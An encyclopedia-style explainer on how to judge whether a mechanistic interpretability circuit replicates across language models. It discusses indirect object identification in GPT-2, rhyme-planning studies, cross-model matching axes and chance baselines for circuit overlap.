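# Criteria for calling a cross-model circuit replication successful

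## What a circuit is, and what it means to find it in another model

In neural network research, a circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. The concept is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal calculations produce its outputs. Researchers usually describe a circuit first in one model, the source model. Determining whether a second model, the target, has the same circuit is harder than it sounds, because researchers can't use the numbering of components in one model to locate their counterparts in another.

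### The parts of a transformer, with small numbers

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Like most large language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. After the last layer, an output stage converts the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

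A toy model illustrates the arithmetic. Its residual stream holds only two numbers, and the output stage uses the first as the logit for "Mary" and the second as the logit for "John". At the last token of a prompt that mentions both names, the stream starts at (1, 1).

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives the tokens weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted average of what it reads from them to the current token's stream. If the toy head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary", where it reads (5, 0), and 0.2 on "John", where it reads (0, 5), it adds (4, 1) and the stream becomes (5, 2). An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately, and its neurons respond to patterns already in the stream. The toy block has one neuron, which responds when the first number exceeds the second by more than 1. Here its activation is 5 − 2 − 1 =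 2, and it adds half of that to the first number, so the stream ends at (6, 2).

The logit difference is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a specified wrong one, here 6 − 2 = 4. Its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities, so "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John" in the toy model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. If the head outputs (0, 0), the stream stays at (1, 1), the neuron stays inactive and the logit difference falls from 4 to 0. The head contributed three of those four points directly and the fourth through the neuron. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though, and Huang (2026) warns in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that it creates activations that never occur in training, so part of the effect may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over other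 prompts, say (2.5, 2.5). The logit difference is again 0, but both names are now at 3.5, so the stream still carries the information that a name is due and loses only which name it is.

Activation patching inserts activations recorded on a different prompt. On a second prompt, whose right answer is "John", the head puts 0.8 of its attention on "John" and writes (1, 4). Inserting that output into the first run brings the stream to (2, 5), leaves the neuron inactive, and makes the logit difference −3. The toy model now gives the wrong name the higher logit, which is good evidence that the head carries the information that decides between the two names.

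### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The correct completion of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such prompts, generated from 15 templates with random names. Across 100,000 examples, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a probability ratio of about 35, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

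They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that lets the inserted activation reach only chosen later components. They kept 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and sorted them by role, meaning what a component does within the circuit, regardless of its location in the model. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

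At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same result indirectly. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next token, "and"; the induction heads match the second "John" to that information and attend to "and". At the final "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the record of the repetition to the name-mover heads. This makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

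The circuit also includes negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. Another group, the backup name-mover heads, does little in normal operation. When the researchers ablated all three name-mover heads at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying.

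| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small (layer.head) | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | names, whose scores it lowers |
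| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies; four resemble name-movers |

The S-inhibition heads provide the clearest causal evidence. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts in which the two people had swapped roles, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, nearly reversing. They also separated two signals in that output, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Position had the larger effect, since reversing it alone lowered the difference to −0.99, while reversing identity alone lowered it to 1.77.

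Parts of this account are less certain than the table suggests. The 26 heads, with the MLP blocks left running, reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the researchers did not work out what the MLP blocks contribute, and ablating every MLP block after the first layer destroys the behaviour. The head count is also uncertain, because the eight backup heads are those that passed a 2% threshold the researchers call arbitrary, and the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads rather than 26. It is therefore better to search another model for the heads' roles than for a particular number of heads.

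### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that such a search could succeed predates the circuit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and made three deliberately speculative claims, the last of which was: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a given angle. They had seen curve detectors in four different vision architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. They required stronger evidence for circuits, which meant finding analogous features over several layers of several models and then showing that the same weights connect them in each.

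Olah and colleagues argue that if universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new model's features in it. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to study a few socially important models one at a time and hope that these stop changing.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, brought the universality hypothesis to language models. Earlier researchers had already assumed that individual heads with the same attention pattern, such as attention to the previous token, recur across models. Olsson and colleagues credit the work on vision models with extending universality from features to circuits. They took the same step from individual attention heads to circuits by analysing what determines where an induction head attends and what it then writes. They define an induction head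 by two properties on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. They examined 34 transformers. Their evidence that these heads drive the use of earlier context is causal in small models without MLP blocks but mostly correlational in large models.

Two outside researchers added comments to that paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported induction heads in two-layer models, each fed by a previous-token head, and tested this mechanism by substituting idealised versions of the heads. Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with an idealised one recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head would cause, and a simple idealisation of the induction head recovered about 65%. Tom Lieberum applied the two-property definition to public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate heads,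 such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. Lieberum's result bears only on the heads' behaviour, while Scherlis's also bears on their wiring.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) takes shared function as the minimal standard for saying that two models share a circuit. Components in both models must meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. Matching head indices cannot be the test because, as Trott points out, a head's index within its layer is arbitrary even between two training runs of one architecture on the same data.

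### Rerunning a study, testing its claim, reusing its recipe

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least three undertakings, and only one of them tests whether a circuit exists in another model.

A rerun repeats a study on the same model. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducing computational results from the same data, as a rerun does, from replicating a study to test its inferences. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an automated evaluator to check 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. This does not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong, because many failures came from simple technical problems, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and an item passed only if it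 passed in three separate runs. Reported accuracy can also differ between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on indirect object identification at 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The two figures are compatible if the later study counted an answer as right only when it scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. Researchers need to settle such differences with a rerun before comparing models, but a rerun cannot show that a second model has the circuit.

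A cross-model replication tests a claim about the source model on the target. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 medium, starting from the roles already identified in GPT-2 small. They ran path patching and report that every role was active in the larger model, but that one had changed. The negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. The only one active in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers its score, and it had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. Merullo and colleagues count this as a minor difference within a successful reproduction. Wang and colleagues had earlier taken a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and were less sure, because not all the heads that directly influenced its output attended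 to the two names. Both models also come from one family, so the result is only weak evidence about transformers from other families.

The third approach reruns the discovery procedure on a new model and accepts whatever it returns. Huang ablated every head in GPT-2 small on a word-copying task, selected the five with the largest effect, and compared them with randomly drawn heads on held-out prompts. The same pipeline on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, again picked five heads whose effect (0.586, in log-probability) far exceeded that of random ones (0.080). The two lists share only head 7 of layer 0. Huang concludes that the protocol works on both models but explicitly declines to infer a shared circuit. This is right, because a procedure that ranks heads by effect will always return a top five, whatever those heads do.

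Work on newer models is often of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes tests of indirect object identification on Mamba, a non-transformer model, as a way to verify that existing tools work there. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports automatically discovered circuits for the task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small. In the Qwen model, a circuit discovered on sentences that introduce the indirect object first scored 0.87 on such sentences and 0.54 on sentences that introduce the subject first. So the recipe may not produce a single circuit even within one model, let alone establish that the circuit is the same as the one in GPT-2 small.

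*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses one recipe to select heads in three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, and uses the result to test the known claim that induction depends on previous-token heads. In Pythia, ablating the selected heads cut accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05% to zero, while ablating random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, ablating the selected heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but ablating random heads also cut it to 1.30%. So the recipe ran on all three models, but the claim has clear support in Pythia and much weaker support in OLMoE. A second way of selecting heads in Pythia gave a set that shared no heads with the first but had nearly the same effect on induction, so a matching effect is not enough to identify a circuit either.

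### What depends on the verdict

People who want to know whether a circuit carries over to another model usually want to reuse something, and what they need to match depends on what they want to reuse.

An explanation of one model's circuit can be reused for another model only if the heads play the same roles in the same order, though they may be in different locations. Someone who knows that GPT-2 small identifies the repeated name can predict that a second mention of "Mary" will cause errors, and expect the same weakness in a target model that works the same way.

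An edit needs more, because somebody has to apply it to particular components. By adjusting four attention heads in GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues raised its accuracy on a different task, naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier, from 49.6% to 93.7%. Nobody could copy that edit to GPT-2 small using the same layer and head numbers, because the smaller model's layer numbers stop at 11. Anyone transferring the edit would have to find the heads that fill the same roles and show that they respond to the intervention in the same way. A difference that hardly matters to the explanation, such as GPT-2 medium's altered negative head, could spoil an edit that relies on that head.

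A monitor reads a component's activations and raises an alarm when they reach some threshold. For this use, the activations must track the behaviour reliably and in a form the monitor can read, but the component need not cause the behaviour. Two name-mover heads can do the same job while writing along different directions and at different scales, and a threshold of 3 in the source model may correspond to 0.3 in the target. If backup heads take over the copying, a monitor attached to the ordinary name-mover heads can also stop raising alarms while the model goes on giving the same answer.

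## Dividing the claim into parts that can succeed or fail separately

To say that a circuit replicates is usually to claim that the target model has certain information, keeps it in a certain place and uses it in a certain way. A target can satisfy some of these claims and fail others, so researchers need to separate them before testing. Otherwise one person can call a result a replication and another can call it a failure. Studies of how language models write rhymes show how this happens.

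### The rhyme-planning result

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing the rhyme only at the end of the line, or planned, choosing the rhyme first and writing the line to fit.

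Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's MLP blocks with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises their findings. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems and did not document the intervention's strength.

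Jacopin divides this result into three claims. Position specificity means the intervention works at only one position in the prompt. Site identity means this position is the newline, several words before the rhyme. Plan representation means features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. Position specificity alone is not evidence of planning. An improvising model would show it too, because the intervention would work only at the last moment, when it can push the output directly. Jacopin had earlier described such a last-moment effect in small models as replicating the Haiku experiment, but he now says it confirmed only position specificity.

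His division leaves out one part of the original result. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that intervening on Haiku also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that they suited the new ending. A model could store a rhyme from the newline onwards without choosing the words before it to fit, so that effect needs a separate test.

### One effective position, with very different effects

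Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3). He combined them with public transcoders in five pairings and ran two of these on two rhyme families each, which made seven test cells. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. He applied the intervention at every token in turn, at eight strengths, and measured the probability that the injected word would come next.

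In every cell the intervention worked at exactly one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cells and the token before it in the seventh. The size of the effect varied so much that Jacopin sorted the results into three tiers by the injected word's absolute probability. In the behavioural tier the probability is at least 0.1, high enough for the word to be a candidate for the model's top prediction. The marginal tier runs from 0.001 to 0.1. Below that is the logit-only tier, where the change is measurable but doesn't affect the text the model produces.

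| Model | Transcoder features | Rhyme family | Probability before | Best probability after | Ratio | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | behavioural |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 806,260 | behavioural |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0091 | 33,860 | marginal |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157 | logit-only |
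| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.4 | logit-only |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 | logit-only |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 | logit-only |

Ratios alone would be misleading. In one Qwen3-0.6B cell, the injected word became 157 times as probable, but its probability was still below five in a million. The tier also depends on the researcher's tools. In the marginal cell, Jacopin first injected a different feature and got a ratio of only 3.5, so a weak effect may mean the researcher picked a poor feature, not that the model lacks the mechanism.

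Position specificity was also an easy test to pass. In the three cells above the logit-only tier, Jacopin replaced the injected rhyme feature with ten random features from the same layer, and separately with ten random directions of the same size. Each random feature promotes a particular word, and most raised that word's probability chiefly at the last token (10 of 10 on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama, 6 of 10 on Qwen3). No random feature raised its word's probability above 0.003, whereas the real features reached 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. So most injected features work best at the end of the prompt, and only the size of the effect is particular to the rhyme features. Even the size is unconvincing in the Qwen3 cell, where the real feature was only four times as strong as the best random one.

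### Looking for the plan at the newline

If a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline before the last line, intervened there and let the models write the whole line. They wrote 8,640 lines, including those without any intervention. On Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and never did without the intervention. The rhyme did not change to match the injected word. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with that word but keeps the poem's own rhyme.

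Jacopin's preregistered scoring rule seemed to show a slight success on Gemma, with 38 of 720 lines ending in the injected rhyme family, compared with 21 without the intervention. But a line could score by ending in a repeated "around". When he counted only lines that did not contain "around", 17 ended in that rhyme family without the intervention and none with it. He chose this stricter rule after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the preregistered one. Even the preregistered count was only 5% of lines, compared with 70% for Haiku.

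He also examined every active feature at the newlines, on one prompt per cell. Features that pointed towards the coming rhyme were about as common there as mid-line, or rarer.

All these tests rely on a transcoder and would miss a plan that its features don't capture. Jacopin's last test used activation patching instead. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the third line's final word, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He then copied the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, from one poem into the other. Gemma's next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The test could detect a rate of 1.4%. Gemma kept the poem's own rhyme in about 30% of lines with or without the patch, so if Gemma had been reading the rhyme from the newline, the other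 poem's rhyme should have appeared about that often after patching.

### Rhyme planning in Qwen3 and in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer of the Qwen3 models and concluded that these models plan very little when writing couplets. Jacopin, however, cites them as having reproduced rhyme planning in these models with cross-layer transcoders.

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning differently from Jacopin. They require both forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a particular word or concept to appear more than one token later, and backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter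 models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. That rate is respectable given that the largest model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

To test backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention and had the model complete them while still steered towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines did not lead up to the new ending any better than the originals. The circuit they traced suggests why. The model stores the rhyming sound at the end of the first line but writes most of the second line without using it, attending back to retrieve it only near the end.

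So the same experiments support "Qwen3 plans rhymes" if planning means storing a rhyme that later determines the ending, but contradict it if planning means composing the line to lead to that ending. Hanna and Ameisen did find both kinds of planning on a simpler task. When given "Someone who handles financial records is" to continue, the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant", which help it choose "an" over "a".

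Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether models contain information about the coming rhyme word and whether they use it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict that word from a model's activations, and then used activation patching to test whether changing the activations at the newline changed the rhyme. The probes could read rhyme information at the newline in the largest model of each of three families. Patching the newline redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, in up to 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). Copying the outputs of five attention heads produced most of that effect. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the newline had almost no influence, and the models relied on the first line's rhyme word throughout.

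*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between smaller models. Steering at the newline changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Rhyme information at the newline | Does changing the newline change the rhyme? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | found in about half of poems | yes | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | yes, in up to 63% of lines | Ma and Rui |
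| Qwen3 32B | yes | almost never | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | almost never | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | yes | Maar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not in the feature examined | no | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | no excess of rhyme features | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 | Jacopin |

The results for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are the best argument for dividing the claim. In both models, the newline mechanism would count as replicated if tested only with probes, but not if tested only with patching. Model size also doesn't fully explain failure, since Llama 3.1 70B lacks an effect that the smaller Gemma 2 9B has.

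### "Not recovered" and "refuted"

Jacopin writes that site identity and plan representation were "not recovered", meaning that none of his tests found them, but he does not call either claim refuted. Refuting a claim requires a test that would very probably have succeeded if the claim were true. His tests may not meet that standard because his protocol differs from the original in several ways.

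The most serious difference between the two studies is how Jacopin found features. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a finished line to the features that had led to it. The tools for this did not exist for Jacopin's transcoders, so he searched for features whose output promoted rhyming words. Such a search favours features that make the model output a word immediately, which are poor candidates for a plan. Lindsey and colleagues also switched off an active plan. The features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the position where his intervention worked, so he was in effect adding a push in the direction opposite to those features. He also estimates that his models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku.

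Activation patching avoids the problems with features, and Ma and Rui's result on Gemma 3 27B shows that patching can detect a newline mechanism where one exists. Jacopin's patching result on Gemma 2 2B therefore comes close to refuting the specific claim that the model takes its rhyme from the newline, at least on the seven poem pairings he used. The newline could still hold a spare copy of the rhyme information, which the model would use only if it could not read the rhyme word itself. Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small behave roughly this way. The result also does not bear on whether Haiku plans.

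An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, he kept improvisation as the simplest explanation but stopped presenting it as a finding, because he had inferred it from the absence of evidence for a plan.

### The target must be able to do the task

A model that cannot perform a task has no behaviour for a circuit to explain, so a missing circuit in such a model is not a failed replication. Before looking for a circuit, researchers should check that the target model performs the task on the test prompts. Jacopin's models never rhymed when given bare prompts, but rhymed up to 78% of the time after a few rhyming lines. How well the model must perform depends on the experiment. Jacopin estimated that his patching test needed a model that rhymed in at least 15% of lines. Gemma rhymed in 20 to 42% on suitable poems and Llama in 0 to 8%,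 so he left Llama out of that test instead of counting it as a failure.

An average score can hide a model's inability to do the task. In Hanna and Ameisen's test of "a" and "an", the two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", which is right for most of the prompts. Scoring the two name orders separately would reveal the same problem in indirect object identification, where a model that always repeats the first name would get half of a balanced set right.

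Researchers should also report more than one measure. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that OLMoE 1B-7B scores the indirect object above the subject on 99.6% of prompts but ranks it first among all tokens on only 58.6%. On most of the remaining prompts, the top-ranked word is not a name. Measuring only the model's top choice would therefore underestimate how well it can tell the two names apart.

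A model that fails the check may still have parts of the mechanism. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models often wrongly chose "a", yet they had features for the planned noun. When Hanna and Ameisen made those features five times as active, the models became much better at choosing "an". Researchers can look for such parts in a model that fails the task, but finding them would not replicate the circuit.

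### Can GPT-2 small identify the indirect object?

The published scores for GPT-2 small conflict. Wang and colleagues found a 99.3% preference for the indirect object. Xu reports 57% for "GPT-2 124M", with the indirect object as the top choice on only 13% of prompts, and concludes that the model does not solve the task.

Both papers contain these figures and compare the scores of the same two names, so the gap cannot come from a stricter scoring rule, though the 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* might. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since Xu used 500 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 61%.

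The prompts' wording is also an unlikely cause. Xu used one template, in which two people went to a place and one "gave" an object to the other. Wang and colleagues used 15, one of which differs from Xu's only because it starts with "After" instead of "When". If their templates were equally common, GPT-2 small must have preferred the right name on at least 89% of the prompts from the "After" template, even if it was perfect on the other 14. Changing the opening word should not lower that rate by 30 points.

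Formatting could matter more. Xu prints the prompt with a space after "to". GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the word that follows, so if the actual prompt also ended in a space, it would be unusual input. But Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B predicted the right name outright on about 90% of the same prompts, so a stray space could be the main cause only if GPT-2 were much more sensitive to it than they are. Xu also chose names that are single tokens in the tokenizers of the three larger models, but doesn't mention GPT-2's. If GPT-2's tokenizer splits some of these names, its scores for them would be for fragments.

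The most likely explanation is that these are different models. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also lists a "GPT-2 124M". That model has the same dimensions as OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but it was trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's public training code, on a web-text dataset called FineWeb-10B. Xu does not say which weights produced the 57%, so this explanation remains an inference. Running both sets of weights on both sets of prompts, with and without the final space, would settle it.

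Because of the low score, Xu decided that small models could not serve as a sanity check for this task, and ablated heads only in the three larger models. If OpenAI's GPT-2 small performs as well as Wang and colleagues reported, Xu skipped the one model in which the method could have been checked against a known circuit.

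## Matching components and wiring

The most literal test for a circuit in a second model is to look for the same components, connected in the same way. Researchers first have to decide which components of the second model correspond to those in the original.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

Head numbers are arbitrary, as Trott pointed out, because a transformer layer adds the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small would not change the model's output for any prompt.

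A head's layer number matters because the head can only use the output of earlier layers. Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare relative depth, for instance the layer's number divided by that of the last layer. GPT-2 small's layers are numbered 0 to 11, and its name-mover heads are in layers 9 and 10, at relative depths of 0.82 and 0.91. In GPT-2 medium, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23, that range corresponds to layers 19 to 21.

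Relative depth is, on average, informative for matching components across models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared attention profiles at ten levels of relative depth across more than 2,000 pairs of models. Agreement was 0.99 between a base model and its derivative, 0.78 between different sizes or versions within a family, and 0.37 between models of different architectures. Shuffling each model's heads before the comparison reduced agreement to zero.

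An average over all heads is a poor guide to any particular one, though. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked for the head whose ablation most impairs indirect object identification. In three Pythia models, its relative depth was 0.73, 0.52 and 0.52. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it was in the last layer, but in the 1.5B and 7B versions it was in the first.

These Qwen heads may not share a role. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads", usually in the first or second layer, in every Llama model it examined and two Qwen models. Ablating them damages many unrelated tasks. In Venkatesh's two larger Qwen models, ablating the first layer's heads also destroyed factual recall, so the "indirect object" head in that layer could be general-purpose. Venkatesh's control for indirect object identification, a random head from the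 middle layers, cannot rule this out. The depth of the most damaging head therefore doesn't establish where a model performs a particular role.

Some researchers compare circuits across models without matching heads. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measures how similar the important heads for two languages are within each model, then compares only those similarity scores between models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares the size of the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models of the same size trained from different random seeds. It tests whether replacing the outputs of each head, and of each pair of heads, with their outputs from another prompt changes the answer. However, two circuits of equal size can have entirely different wiring.

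The mechanism dictates the order of the roles but not their exact layers. If S-inhibition heads determine where name-mover heads attend, they must come before the name-mover heads in any model.

### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond. The examples below are invented claims about name-mover heads.

| Axis | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
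| Functional | what the components do | heads in both models copy the attended name to the output |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | the heads appear after about 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | absolute layer or relative depth | the heads are about 85% of the way through the model |
| Relational | how they interact with other components | S-inhibition heads determine where they attend |
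| Configurational | the region of weight or activation space they occupy | their weights lie in the same region |

Induction heads agree across models on the first four axes. Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth. Function remains his minimal standard, and he uses the other axes to describe differences and to raise confidence that two circuits are the same.

He tried out the developmental and positional axes on "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one before it, like the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

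R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head sends from token i to token j. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Trott measured it on ten English stories, in nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 points in training.

Timing was consistent across the four model sizes, with strong 1-back attention emerging at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The training curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores. The heads varied more in their position in the network. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the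 seed. Across sizes, Trott found only a modest peak in the middle layers. Scoring the heads differently also changed the positional results, but not the developmental ones.

The correlations probably overstate the agreement in timing. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and any two curves that are low at first and high later will correlate strongly. The models also learned from the same data, so models trained on other text may not follow the same schedule. Trott measured only attention and did not ablate the heads, so he has shown that the heads attend similarly but not that they have the same function.

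Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that disambiguates it, as from "lamb" to "marinated". The best candidates in Pythia-14M were halfway through the model, while the six strongest in Pythia-410M were all in the first quarter, so neither absolute nor relative position matched fully, even within one model family. Ablating the candidates impaired performance in both models, but about 30 times less in the larger one. The heads' roles may also differ, since several heads in the larger model still attended to the disambiguating word when it was a different part of speech, and no heads in the smaller model did so consistently.

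### Counting shared components

Components do correspond directly when the two models are checkpoints of one training run, or a model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers can then count how many the circuits share. The Jaccard index of circuits A and B is the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Recall is the share of the source circuit A that is also in the target circuit B, |A ∩ B| / |A|. If a fine-tuned GPT-2 small has a 40-head circuit that includes 20 of the original 26 heads, recall is 20/26, or 0.77, and the Jaccard index is 20/46, or 0.43. Recall is easy to inflate by making the target circuit larger. A circuit of all 144 heads would have a recall of 1 but a Jaccard index of only 0.18. The overlap coefficient in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) has the same weakness because it divides the number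 of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit.

Neither number means much without its chance level. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, worked this out for ecologists who compare which islands two bird species inhabit. If two independent random sets include each item with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected index is

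E[J] = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a model's components, a given component is in both with probability 0.01 and in at least one with probability 0.19, so the expected index is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. If each circuit contains a random half of the components, the expected index is 0.33. An index of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for the smaller circuits but slightly below it for the larger ones.

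Chung and colleagues subtract the expected value and then test whether the remainder could be due to chance. The test matters when circuits are small. Two random sets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small share 1.4 heads on average, but about one pair in seven shares three or more, which gives an index of at least 0.12.

The assumption that every component is equally likely to be included also fails for real circuits. If both circuits lie entirely in the later half of the model, 10% of all components is 20% of the components in that half, and the index expected by chance rises to 0.11. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), MLP blocks make up the vast majority of the components shared by circuits for different tasks, so an index that mixes them with attention heads can be high for almost any pair of tasks. A better baseline draws random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks from each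 layer as the circuits being compared. The discovery method should also be the same in both models, because two methods can return circuits that overlap only weakly, even for one task in one model.

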